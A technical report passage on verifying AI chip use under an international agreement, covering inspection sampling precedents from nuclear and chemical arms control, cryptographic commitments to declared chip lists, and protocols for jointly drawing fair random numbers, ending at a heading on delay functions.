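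Inspectors learn little from an annual count about what happens during the rest of the year. Under its standard agreement with states, the IAEA usually gives a week's notice of routine inspections, or 24 hours' notice for places that hold more sensitive material. An operator could use that time to move material or adjust its records. The agreement therefore allows the agency to make some routine inspections without warning, on the principle of random sampling.

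Inspectors who arrive without warning can still miss material, because much of what a fuel plant handled on Monday may have left by Thursday. The operator could also keep its records vague until the inspectors arrived, then fill them in to match whatever was still there. At some plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium, the IAEA deals with this by combining short-notice random inspections with a "mailbox", in which the operator regularly files details of material it has received or produced, or is about to ship. Early mailboxes might be a sealed box or a protected computer, and later systems could send the filings electronically. The operator can't change a filing afterwards, and it keeps the material on site for an agreed period so that inspectors have a chance to see it.

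Suppose the plant files details of 100 fuel assemblies on Monday and has to keep the assemblies until Friday. If inspectors arrive on Wednesday, they open the mailbox, choose some of the assemblies at random and measure them. To understate the uranium in them, the operator would have had to file false figures on Monday, before knowing whether inspectors would come. If nobody comes that week, the filing stays in the mailbox, and inspectors can compare it with later reports.

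The mailbox binds only the operator. Inspectors pick the day and the items, and the standard agreement gives the operator no way to check that they chose at random. States accept this because they trust the IAEA as an international body, or at least trust it more than they trust each other.

### Choosing the measuring equipment at random

Inspectors need to trust their instruments as well as their sample. This is especially hard with nuclear warheads. A device that has measured a warhead might contain secrets about the warhead's design, so the owner won't let a foreign inspector take the device away. But if the owner supplies the device and keeps it, the device may show a green light no matter what is in front of it.

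*Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, a 2010 Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a way around this. The host presents several supposedly identical copies of the device. The inspectors randomly choose one to measure the warhead and another to take home, where they can dismantle it and examine its hardware and software at leisure. That second copy has never been near a warhead, so it holds no secrets. If the two copies are identical, checking one is as good as checking the other.

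Cheating is less likely to succeed when there are more copies and inspectors take more of them home. With two copies, a host that doctors one has a 50% chance that the inspectors use the doctored copy and take the good one home. With ten copies and one taken home, the host's best plan is to doctor five, which succeeds about 28% of the time. If the inspectors take three of the ten home, its best plan is to doctor two, which succeeds about 13% of the time. These figures assume a fair draw and a laboratory that always detects a doctored copy.

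They also assume that both copies stay unchanged, and the paper's main warning concerns this assumption. According to MacArthur and colleagues, random selection is often treated as a cure-all when it only replaces one problem with another. Inspectors no longer need to examine a device in a hurry inside the host's building, but they must be sure that nobody alters or swaps either copy after the choice. That is difficult when the measuring copy is a large machine deep inside another country.

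One proposal is to build the equipment from modules, as in a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. Inspectors can transport and test one slab much more easily than a whole detector, and the host can produce spares more cheaply. But very small parts are easier to lose track of.

New START used a cautious version of the same idea for radiation detectors. The side supplying the detectors first provided one example of each model for the other side to buy or examine. It then stored one to three sets at the point of entry, in containers that the inspecting side had sealed. On arrival, the inspectors checked the seals, picked a set and tested it. Because the example was not drawn at random from the stored sets, a clean result showed only that the model was sound, and the stored sets depended on the seals for protection.

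### What carries over to chips

The most useful practice to adopt is making the operator declare the facts before anyone chooses what to check. The crucial fact about a chip is what it has computed, just as the crucial fact about a missile was how many warheads it carried. The operator could file daily records of each chip's use, as a fuel plant does with its mailbox, using a cryptographic commitment instead of a sealed box.

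Choosing in stages also transfers well to AI chips. Inspectors could announce a visit, name the data centre after they arrive in the country and draw the sample of chips only once they are inside. New START's ban on movement would have to be much broader, covering software and stored records as well as hardware. An operator can wipe a chip's memory from another building in seconds, whereas nobody can remove a missile from a silo unnoticed in an hour.

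Letting inspectors choose freely is harder to defend for chips. It might work between two countries with similar numbers of chips and equal rights to inspect each other. It would work less well if a few countries owned most of the world's AI chips and the rest did the inspecting, because the inspected countries could not retaliate. Chips also hold more worth stealing. New START inspectors counted covered warheads, whereas someone examining an AI chip may come close to a company's model weights.

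The chemical inspectors' experience suggests keeping any weights simple. Member states argued for years over a formula whose finer points had little effect. Giving every chip the same chance of selection would avoid most of that argument, but it isn't neutral. A country with 100 times as many chips would receive about 100 times as many inspections, whereas the geographical formula for chemical plants gives a country with 100 times as many plants only four times as many inspections. Large chip owners might object, and negotiators would have to agree on the weights before the first draw.

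Random selection could suit AI chips better than it suits warhead detectors. Factories make chips by the thousand, so inspectors could take spare copies from the same batch to a laboratory and look for hidden changes. They could do the same with the network taps and other devices that monitor a data centre. But the Los Alamos warning still applies in full, because inspectors cannot learn from a clean spare whether someone has since altered or swapped a chip in use. Those chips may spend years in a building that the operator controls.

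These practices offer little guidance on how to prove that a selection was fair. Moscow and Washington could each retaliate if the other abused its inspections, and the OPCW and the IAEA can rely on some trust from their members. A company inspected by its own regulator, or a country inspected by a rival, may be able neither to retaliate nor to trust the inspectors.

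## Fixing the list of accelerators before the draw

The operator decides which chip goes in each position on the declared list, so the list has to close before the random number exists.

### What an operator can do with a known seed

Suppose an operator has ten chips, A to J, and used D and H in a forbidden run. The inspector will examine one chip, chosen by the same rule as before. The seed is divided by the number of chips on the list, and the remainder plus one gives the chip's position. With the same seed, 4,827, the remainder is 7, so the rule picks position 8. On an honest alphabetical list that is chip H, and the inspector finds evidence of the run.

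An operator that learns the seed before it submits the list can avoid this in several ways.

| What the operator does | Chips on the list | Position picked | Chip examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists A to J honestly | 10 | 8 | H |
| Swaps G and H | 10 | 8 | G |
| Adds a spare chip, K, at the end | 11 | 10 | J |
| Leaves out A, a harmless chip | 9 | 4 | E |

D and H remain on all of these lists, so nobody could later complain that the operator had left them out. Leaving out H would backfire, because the rule would then pick position 4 on a list of nine, which is D.

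In the procedure set out at the start, the seed depends partly on the list commitment, so the operator can't arrange a list around a fixed seed. But if it knows the random number before committing to the list, it can still grind, changing one salt at a time and recomputing the seed until the draw selects no chip that took part in a forbidden run. If 1,000 of its 100,000 chips took part and the inspector examines 771, an honest draw would miss all 1,000 about once in 2,400 times. The operator would therefore need about 2,400 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer could make in seconds.

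### What identifies a chip

Each entry needs an identifier that belongs to one chip and stays with it. People can move printed serial numbers between chips, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using them for screening and then confirming a chip's identity by attestation. In attestation, a chip that is switched on answers a challenge using a secret key stored inside it.

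Nvidia already fuses such a key, called the Device Identity Key, into each of its GPUs and signs a matching certificate, according to the security analysis *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A hash of that certificate would make a good identifier for the list. The operator can't sign on Nvidia's behalf, so it can't add nonexistent chips to the list.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that someone with the right laboratory equipment might extract the key. Another device could then impersonate the chip. The paper proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In its test, different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run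 of about three seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

An inspector who checked 771 genuine chips with a 1.2% error rate would wrongly doubt about nine of them, and telling 100,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel also say they still need to show that the fingerprints stay stable after transport and at different temperatures. For now, fingerprints are better as a second check on a suspicious chip than as the identifier on the list.

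### Building the commitment

Once it has an identifier for every chip, the operator can build the commitment in five steps.

1. It writes one entry for each chip, with the identifier, the printed serial number, and the rack and slot where the chip sits.
2. It sorts the entries by identifier, lowest first, and numbers them from 1.
3. It adds a fresh salt to each entry and hashes the result.
4. It combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
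5. It signs the top value together with the number of entries and the date. An independent party time-stamps the signed statement, and the operator publishes it before the deadline.

The agreed sort order allows only one arrangement of any given set of chips, so the operator cannot choose how to arrange the list. In the ten-chip example, swapping G and H would break the rule, and opening positions 7 and 8 together would reveal the swap.

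The signature stops the operator from disowning the list later. The time stamp has to come from someone else because the operator sets its own clocks. The signed statement should include the number of entries because the selection rule uses it and nobody can read it from the top value.

An operator could also sign several lists and, after the draw, present whichever one suits it. The rule should therefore name one place of publication, accept only the list published there, and treat signing more than one list for the same draw as a violation.

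After the draw, the operator reveals the 771 chosen entries, their salts, and the hashes from the tree needed to prove them. Proving each entry separately would take 17 hashes, or about 13,100 in total. Because the paths through the tree overlap, one combined proof needs only about 4,700 hashes, or some 150 kilobytes. The inspector reads the 771 entries and sees only hashes in place of the other 99,229.

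### From sealed envelopes to the 2019 escrow

Arms control researchers developed most of this method for nuclear weapons. In 2005 the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a report on monitoring stockpiles, addressed the problem that states would not exchange detailed inventories until they trusted each other, but would struggle to build that trust without exchanging them. The chapter compared its solution to a stack of sealed, numbered envelopes, each containing the record of one weapon. A state hands over the whole stack at the start and later opens the envelopes that the other side picks.

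The state would encrypt each record with a separate key or hand over a hash of each record. Every record would include a field of random characters as a salt. Inspectors could pick hashes at random, ask for the matching records, and then ask to see the weapons. Perry and Zhukov (2025) note in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed similar commitments in 1990 for NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

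The National Academies also suggested adding dummy records if a state wanted to hide how many weapons it had. Dummies would complicate a draw of chips, because the inspector would have to discard each one drawn and draw again. The inspector could also soon estimate the number of dummies from the discards.

In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) developed the idea for warheads. Inspectors would compare the opened entries with what they found at a site, without attaching tags to anything. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) applied it to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites, and North Korea did not want to hand over what could become a list of targets. Under their scheme, North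 Korean diplomats could commit to the entire declaration by bringing a single hash on a piece of paper.

#### Layers

Each site's entry in the escrow has two layers. The outer message contains a random number chosen by the declaring state, a second random number from the inspectors, the type of facility, its coordinates and status, and a hash of the inner message. The inner message lists the quantities of warheads, missiles, plutonium and uranium at the site. The state can therefore reveal where a site is long before it reveals what is there, and it can't change the inner message in between.

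A chip's entry could have its identifier and location in the outer layer and a hash of its usage records in the inner layer. Closing the list would fix the records too, much as filing to the IAEA's mailbox does. The operator could publish the outer layer for the chosen chips and show the inner layer only to the inspector. The inner layer needs its own salt because anyone who reads the outer layer also sees the inner hash and could try to guess what produced it.

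#### Freshness

The inspectors' random number proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. For chips, this complements the time stamp. If the inspector sends a number at nine in the morning and an independent party stamps the finished list at five, the operator must have built the commitment during those eight hours and can't have reused one from last year. It could still copy last year's data into a new commitment, because the number shows when the hashes were computed, not when anyone last counted the chips. The draw needs a different random number, one that appears only after the list closes.

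Philippe and colleagues also describe how to link repeated declarations. Each time, the state signs its new commitment together with a hash of the previous signed one. If the state later replaced an old declaration, the hash in the next one would no longer match it.

#### One leaf for every place

The escrow's tree has a leaf (an endpoint) for every point on a map grid. A grid with a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude has 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200, points over North Korea. Each point's coordinates, written in binary, form an 18-digit string that gives the path from the top of the tree to that point's leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Only 100 to 200 leaves would describe sites, and each of the others would contain a commitment that nothing is there.

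A state therefore can't give two descriptions of the same place or avoid describing it. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf described a site, inspectors could check it in due course. If the leaf was empty, they would need a special inspection to confirm that nothing forbidden was happening there.

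In a data centre, the equivalent of the map is a floor plan with a leaf for every chip slot. Two chips could not occupy the same slot on the list, and an inspector standing at a rack could ask for the leaf of any slot in view. The same chip could still be listed in two slots. Giving every possible identifier its own leaf would prevent that, but there are far too many identifiers for a full tree. Philippe and colleagues mention other data structures that avoid storing the empty leaves.

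A tree like this is better for looking things up than for sampling. Even with 200 sites, a random point on the North Korean grid would have only a 1 in 756 chance of being a site. Most slots in a busy data centre do hold a chip, so an inspector could draw slots at random and skip the empty ones after checking that they were empty. A numbered list of chips is simpler, provided inspectors have another way to catch duplicates.

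### Warhead passports and zero-knowledge proofs

Perry and Zhukov replace occasional declarations with a continuous record. Each warhead has a "passport", to which its owner adds an entry whenever it moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. An entry has 11 fields, including the time, location, operation and staff responsible. The owner salts and hashes each field separately and joins the hashes in a small Merkle tree, so it can later reveal the location without naming the staff. One field contains the top value of the tree for the warhead's previous entry, which links the entries in a chain. The other country receives only the new top value, so it can't tell which warhead the entry concerns or how many warheads there are.

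The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules without revealing anything else. These rules require, for example, that times increase, journeys take a plausible number of hours, and some operations happen at designated sites. At agreed intervals, the other country picks entries and asks to see particular fields. In the prototype, producing a proof took about 33 minutes, after four or five minutes of preparation, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds.

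Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the entries in a list of chips are in order, that no chip appears twice, and that every identifier has a valid signature from the manufacturer. They could also show that a new list differs from the last one only by the additions, removals and repairs that the operator reported. Without them, an inspector can check these things only for the entries that the operator opens.

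The computing time needed to prove changes to the list looks manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If each replacement took as long to prove as a warhead entry, the proofs would take one machine about 280 hours a year. Proving that all 100,000 entries were in order would take much longer. Hash functions designed for these proofs would help, since Perry and Zhukov report that some need less than a hundredth as many steps as SHA-256. Their type of proof also requires a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so both sides would have to take part in the setup.

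No proof about the operator's data can show that a chip is in its rack or that the list is complete. Perry and Zhukov rely on governments needing accurate warhead databases for their own safety, because a state that kept false records might lose track of a weapon. A company that loses track of a chip faces no comparable danger. For a first agreement, having the operator open some extra entries would be simpler than using zero-knowledge proofs, and more people could understand the check. Zero-knowledge proofs become worth the trouble if the operator refuses to show anything beyond the selected entries.

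### How a list can fail

#### Duplicates and omissions

Duplicate entries let an operator leave chips off the list without changing the total. Suppose purchase records show 100,000 chips. The operator omits the 1,000 it used in a forbidden run and lists 1,000 harmless ones twice. The list still has 100,000 entries, but the draw can't select any chip used in that run.

Patton and Podvig guard against duplicates by opening two entries from a state's list of empty missile silos, although only one silo is needed. On a long list, a sample is unlikely to contain both copies. With 771 chips drawn from the 100,000, the chance of drawing both copies of any chip is only about 6%. Sorting the list makes duplicates much easier to find because the two copies must be adjacent. If the operator also opens the entry after each selected one, the chance of finding a duplicate exceeds 99.9%. The operator could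 place the second copies elsewhere on the list, but then the opened identifiers would probably be out of order.

Sorting also helps an inspector check whether a chip found in a rack is on the list. If the chip isn't listed, the operator can't produce an entry for it, and opening the two neighbouring entries between which it would have appeared proves that it is absent. The National Academies noted that finding one weapon without a valid serial number or tag would itself be evidence of a violation. The same rule for chips would make omissions risky wherever inspectors can look around, though not at a site they don't know about.

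#### Short salts

In Patton and Podvig's worked example, each of the 200 entries has a ten-digit salt, and the state publishes the names of all 300 silos. An outsider could look for the empty silos by trying every name with every salt, which makes three trillion combinations. A good graphics card can compute about ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so if the published hashes were full length, the search would take about five minutes. Trying 100,000 known chip serial numbers with every salt would take a little over a day.

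This attack leaves no trace, because the outsider needs only the published hashes. The rule should therefore require long salts from the start, such as 32 random bytes, and inspectors can check the length in every entry they open. Each chip also needs its own salt. If all entries shared one, opening a single entry would reveal it, and outsiders could then test every serial number they knew. A Merkle tree limits the damage from poor salts, because the operator publishes only the top value at first and later reveals the individual hashes of only a few unselected chips.

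#### Shortened hashes

The same example shortens each hash to eight characters, perhaps only to fit it on the page. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, fewer than the ten billion possible salts. For any other silo the state might prefer to show, there is about a 90% chance that some ten-digit salt gives the same shortened hash. After the draw, the state could search for that salt and use it to claim that the entry was for the other silo, and the check would succeed.

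Shortening the hashes in the example protects the list from outsiders, because nearly every silo name would match a shortened hash with some salt, and they couldn't tell which name was right. Using full hashes with the example's short salts would stop the state from changing its entries but would expose the list, so the hashes and the salts both have to be long.

A full-length hash can also become unsafe if researchers find a weakness in the function. In 2005 the National Academies used SHA-1 as their main example and reported that nobody had found a deficiency in it. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, a result that specialists had expected for years. This risk is serious for a nuclear declaration that must stay sealed for decades, but less so for a chip list that inspectors check within days.

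Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov join the output of an American function to that of a Russian one, so that a cheat would have to defeat both to change an entry. This doesn't strengthen secrecy in the same way, because if either function leaked information about its input, the combined hash would leak it too.

#### Repairs after the list closes

Some chips will fail between the closing of the list and the inspection. At the rate in the American study, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week. The list should still not change, because letting the operator update it would restore the opportunity that the early deadline was meant to remove. The operator can instead log each replacement when it happens and keep the old chip on site until the inspection ends. If the draw selects a failed chip, the inspector examines that chip and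 not its replacement. Other chip movements can wait until the inspection is over. The National Academies proposed a similar freeze at weapon stores, from the moment inspectors choose a site until they finish.

The operator could destroy a selected chip and report that it had failed, since inspectors may be unable to verify a dead chip's identity or read its records. But selected chips should rarely fail by chance. If the list closes a week before the inspection, two or more of the 771 selected chips would fail by chance in only about one draw in 470. An operator that had used 1,000 of its chips in a forbidden run would expect seven or eight of them in the sample, and could not plausibly claim that they had all failed in the same week. If the sample contained only one implicated chip, the excuse might work, unless the operator had to report failures as they happened and the log showed none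 before the draw.

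## Drawing a random number jointly

Once the operator has closed the declared list, the draw needs a random number that neither the operator nor the inspector can predict or choose. The two can generate one without relying on anyone else. Each contributes a secret number, and if either picked its number at random, the combination is random too. The weakness is that whichever side finishes last sees the result first and can refuse to complete the draw.

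### Flipping a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a newly divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to decide by phone who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost even if it lands heads.

In Blum's solution, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it, which commits her to that number. Bob, who hasn't seen the number, guesses whether it is odd or even. Alice then reveals it, and Bob scrambles it himself to check that she didn't switch numbers after hearing his guess.

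An ordinary scrambling function might still reveal whether the number is odd, so Blum used squares. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes and publishes the product, *n*. Alice picks a number, squares it, divides the result by *n* and sends Bob the remainder. Several numbers have squares that leave the same remainder. Half of these numbers are of one kind and half of another, and anyone who sees a number can tell which kind it is. If *n* is 21, for example, the squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave remainder 4, with 2 and 19 of one kind and 5 and 16 of the other.

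Bob guesses the kind, and the remainder doesn't help him. Alice can't switch kinds unless she can factor *n*, because two roots of different kinds reveal a factor (when *n* is 21, the roots 5 and 2 differ by 3, which divides 21). Researchers have since factored numbers of 160 digits, and a salted hash now serves the same purpose more simply.

Some tool of this kind is necessary because, as Maji and Wang point out, if both sides had unlimited computing power and could only exchange messages, one of them could always force the outcome.

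### Commit-reveal

For a draw of chips, the two sides need a long random string instead of a single coin toss.

1. The operator picks a random string *a* of 256 bits, and the inspector picks a string *b* in the same way.
2. Each side publishes a commitment, which is the hash of its name, the number of the draw, its string and a salt.
3. When both commitments are public, each side opens its own by publishing the string and the salt.
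4. Each side recomputes the other's hash. If both hashes match, the random number is *R* = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose there are eight chips, so three bits are enough. If the operator's string is 110 and the inspector's is 011, the result is 101, which is binary for 5. Adding 1 selects chip 6.

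Proving that the result is random takes only a few lines. Suppose *b* is uniform, meaning that all 2^256 possible strings are equally likely, and independent of *a*. Take any possible result *r*. For a given *a*, the result is *r* only if *b* equals *a* ⊕ *r*. That is one particular string, so its probability is 2^−256 whatever *a* is. Averaging over the operator's possible choices gives

P(*R* = *r*) = Σ P(*a*) × 2^−256 = 2^−256.

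Every result is therefore equally likely, even if the operator chose its string to bias the result. The operator has the same protection, by the same argument with *a* and *b* swapped.

Each side needs to trust only its own source of randomness. An operator that distrusts its computers can roll an ordinary die 100 times, which gives slightly more than 256 bits. Outsiders get less assurance because, although they can check that the strings match the commitments, the operator and inspector could have colluded and agreed on both strings beforehand. Adding a third contributor whom the outsiders trust, such as a treaty secretariat, would solve this, because the proof works for any number of contributors as long as one is honest.

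### What the commitments prevent

The proof relies on *b* being independent of *a*. *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023) compares the simplest joint draw to rock-paper-scissors. If everyone could announce their numbers at exactly the same moment, nobody would need commitments. But messages take time, so the last party to announce can see the others' numbers first. An operator that already knows *b* and wants a particular result *r* can get it by announcing *b* ⊕ *r*.

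If a commitment isn't binding, the operator can use the same trick one step later. The operator waits for the inspector to reveal their string, works out which string of its own would give a harmless sample, and claims to have committed to that one. Full-length hashes prevent this, but shortened ones like those in the missile-silo example would not.

If a commitment isn't hiding, the inspector can read *a* before choosing *b*. A 256-bit random string is too long to guess, so its hash is secure even without a salt, as Choi, Manoj and Bonneau note. The salt is an easy precaution in case somebody uses a shorter string.

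The operator can defeat the draw by copying the inspector's commitment, even when the commitments are both binding and hiding. Suppose the inspector commits first and the operator publishes an identical commitment without knowing what is inside. After the inspector opens its commitment, the operator reveals the same string and salt. The two strings cancel, so *R* is all zeros.

An operator that plans to copy the other side's commitment knows before closing its list that *R* will be all zeros. It can try different salts in the list until that result selects only harmless chips, which would take about 2,400 attempts in the earlier example with 100,000 chips. Rejecting identical commitments is not always enough, because some commitment schemes let a cheat alter a copy so that it looks new but opens to a related value. Hashing each side's name with its string prevents simple copying, because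 the copied commitment opens to the wrong name.

### Refusing to open

The proof also assumes that both sides open their commitments. If the operator opens last, it can see *b*, compute the sample and find out whether the inspectors will examine a chip from the forbidden run. If they will, it can report a crashed server and ask for another draw. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a real crash.

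Let *q* be the chance that a fair draw selects none of the implicated chips, and let *k* be the number of times the operator can force a redraw. The inspectors catch it only if all *k* + 1 draws go against it, which has probability (1 − *q*)^(*k*+1). Its chance of escape is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*k*+1).

| Redraws the operator can force | Escape if *q* = 10% | Escape if *q* = 1 in 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
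| 0 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.46% |

If *q* is 10% and there is no limit on redraws, the operator always escapes, after nine refusals on average. A large sample makes *q* very small, and each redraw then adds only about *q* to the chance of escape, so refusing is much less useful. The inspectors would have to examine about twice as many chips to cancel the effect of ten refusals when *q* is 10%.

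An inspector can also gain by refusing, but less. If a fair draw selects 771 of 100,000 chips, a particular chip that the inspector wants to examine has a 0.77% chance of being selected. One refusal raises this to 1.5%, and ten raise it to about 8%.

### Cleve's theorem

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can remove the advantage completely, even if each side reveals its string a little at a time.

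The theorem concerns protocols for agreeing on a single random bit. The bias of a bit is the distance between its chance of being 0 and one half. Suppose a protocol has *r* rounds, with one message each way in every round, and two honest parties agree on the bit with probability ½ + ε. Then one party can cheat, using only a feasible amount of computation, and give the other party's bit a bias of at least

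ε / (4*r* + 1).

If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound is 1/(8*r* + 2). The bias is therefore at least 10 percentage points with one round and at least about 0.12 points with 100 rounds.

The proof considers the answer each party would give if the other stopped responding at each point in the exchange. The two answers are independent before any messages are sent and match by the end, so the agreement must build up along the way. At some point, therefore, one party has information about the outcome that would not affect the other's answer if the exchange stopped there. That party can cheat by quitting then if the outcome looks bad. Cleve described 4*r* + 1 such strategies and showed that their average bias is at least the bound, so at least one strategy reaches it.

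Cleve showed that two parties cannot jointly produce a perfectly fair coin flip. They therefore cannot produce a perfectly fair seed for choosing chips either, because they could use the seed's first bit as a coin flip.

But the theorem applies only when an honest party must produce a result even if the other quits. Blum's protocol is fair if the honest party may instead stop and declare the other a cheat, which cryptographers call security with abort. If the honest party has to produce a bit anyway and tosses its own coin, a cheat who wants heads gets it three times in four. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) gives this bias of a quarter for Blum's protocol.

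The theorem also allows two parties to make the bias very small. Cleve described a protocol that flips many coins and takes the majority, so that quitting changes at most one of them. With *r* rounds, its bias is proportional to 1/√*r*. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) reduced this to about 1/(4*r*), close to Cleve's limit. Its protocol first reveals the real result in a secret round. A cheating party learns nothing useful before that round and gains almost nothing by quitting after it, so it has to guess which round it is.

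For a whole seed, Moran and colleagues' bound is about 1/(2*r) when *r* is large. With 1,000 rounds, an operator could raise its chance of escape from 10% to roughly 10.05%. Inspectors would hardly notice a difference that small, but the paper leaves open the problem of finding a version efficient enough for practical use.

Larger groups can achieve complete fairness if most members are honest and everyone can broadcast to everyone else. Cleve extended his impossibility result to groups in which half the members may cheat. An inspector and an operator therefore can't achieve complete fairness by each bringing the same number of loyal allies.

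### Dealing with refusal

The agreement has to specify what happens when a side doesn't open. The table compares possible rules, assuming the operator opens last and would escape a fair draw 10% of the time.

| If a side doesn't open | Chance of escape | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Draw again, up to ten times | 69% | Refusing carries no penalty |
| Use a result fixed in advance | Nearly 100% | The operator can arrange its list to suit |
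| Treat the missing string as zero | 19% | Refusing carries no penalty |
| Count it as a violation | 10% | The penalty is large enough |
| Let others open the string | 10% | Most of them are honest |
| Hide every result behind a slow computation | 10% | Nobody can finish it early enough to choose |

The simplest precaution is not to let the operator open last. In Blum's arrangement only one side commits, and that can be the inspector. It publishes its commitment, the operator replies with its own string in the clear, and the inspector then opens the commitment. The operator can still quit before replying, but it doesn't yet know the result, so its chance of escape stays at *q*. The inspector could also wait until its staff were inside the data centre before opening.

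With this order, only the inspector can refuse after seeing the result. An operator may not accept that, and a corrupt inspector could use it to protect a favoured company. The agreement still needs a rule for refusals.

#### Default values

A result fixed in advance is the worst default. The operator knows it before closing its list, so it can try different salts until the default selects only harmless chips. If each salt has a *q* = 10% chance of achieving this, it takes about ten attempts. The operator then opens its commitment if the real draw is favourable, and otherwise refuses so that the default applies.

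Replacing only the missing string is better, but a predictable replacement still fails. If the rule treats a missing string as zero, the operator can compare *a* ⊕ *b* with *b* alone and choose the result it prefers. It escapes if either is favourable, which happens 19% of the time, the same as with one forced redraw. Its refusals are harder to spot, however, because it refuses only when the original result is bad and the replacement is favourable, which happens in 9% of draws. If it could only ask for a redraw, it would have to refuse every bad result, or 90% of draws.

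Ethereum, a large blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), has this weakness. It uses a form of commit-reveal called RANDAO to decide which participants add the next blocks of entries and earn the rewards. Each participant contributes during a 12-second turn, 32 turns produce one random number, and a missing contribution counts as zero. *Pseudo-MDPs* (Reynouard, 2025) gives the example of a participant who can contribute and receive two future turns, or stay silent and receive five. By staying silent, the participant loses one turn's reward now but gains three extra turns later, and can blame a network fault.

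A participant who controls the last *k* turns can choose among 2^*k* results. An operator would have the same choice in a chip draw with many contributors if its allies opened last. With *q* at 10%, three allies who open or stay silent as the operator wishes would give it eight results to choose from and a 57% chance of escape.

Even an unpredictable default leaves the chance of escape at 19%, because an operator facing a bad result can refuse to open its string and get a second chance at a good one. To prevent this, the unpredictable number has to enter the calculation whether or not anyone refuses. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes a lottery that does this by adding a public value that appears only after the deadline for opening. Players then have to decide whether to open before they can compute either result. The draw is still vulnerable to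 the source of the public value. If the source leaks the value early to the operator, the operator can again choose between two results, and if the source can choose the value after seeing the strings, it controls the draw.

#### Penalties

Blum foresaw that Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob's message never arrived. His protocol therefore has both sides sign their messages, so that a court can force them to finish. Two rival states have no such court, but their agreement can treat a refusal to finish as a violation.

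The penalty doesn't have to be as large as the penalty for the forbidden run. Let *L* be what the operator loses if inspectors discover the run, and let *F* be the penalty for refusing. After an unfavourable draw, opening costs *L*. Refusing costs *F*, plus a new draw in which the operator loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. Refusing therefore pays only if

*F* + (1 − *q*)*L* < *L*, or *F* < *qL*.

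With *q* at 10%, a penalty of one tenth of *L* is enough to deter refusal, however many redraws are allowed. But if the operator can predict that the default will be favourable, it gains by refusing whenever *F* is less than *L*, so the necessary penalty is ten times larger.

*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) studied penalties for missing the last turns to contribute to Ethereum's random number, with heavier penalties for consecutive misses. In its models, large enough penalties made honest participation the best strategy or very close to it. The penalty needed depended on how much a cheater could gain, which is hard to estimate for a secret training run.

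Another objection from Choi, Manoj and Bonneau is that penalties also fall on participants whose equipment fails. An attacker could block someone else's message to get them punished. This is a serious problem when a turn lasts 12 seconds, but much less so for an inspection. A 256-bit string can be written as 64 characters, and an operator given a day to deliver it could read it out over the telephone. An operator with several copies and several ways to send them would have little excuse for failing. The harder question is whether governments would punish a refusal without other evidence of a violation.

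#### Sharing the string

Each side could instead give other parties the means to open its string. In secret sharing, the owner splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them, called the threshold, is enough to recover it and fewer reveal nothing. For a threshold of two, the secret can be the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 5 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the holders receive the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can draw the line and read off 5, but one holder alone can't tell which line to draw. Real schemes use remainders instead of ordinary heights, and they use curves instead of lines for thresholds above two.

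An operator might hand out useless pieces, so the holders must be able to check them before anyone opens a string. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe schemes in which the owner publishes encrypted pieces with proofs that anyone can verify.

Suppose five neutral countries hold the pieces and any three can recover the string. The operator would need the help of three countries either to block recovery or to learn the inspector's string early. A lower threshold would make blocking harder but leaks easier. Both protections hold as long as a majority of the countries is honest, which is consistent with Cleve's theorem.

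Oasis' *ADR 0007* (2020), a design proposal from a blockchain project, combines commit-reveal with this kind of secret sharing. If a round fails, the protocol disqualifies the participants responsible and starts again. But restarting draws a new number, so a group large enough to block recovery could look at the result first and force a restart if it didn't like the number. An inspection agreement that uses secret sharing therefore needs a penalty for holders who don't release their pieces.

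#### Delay functions

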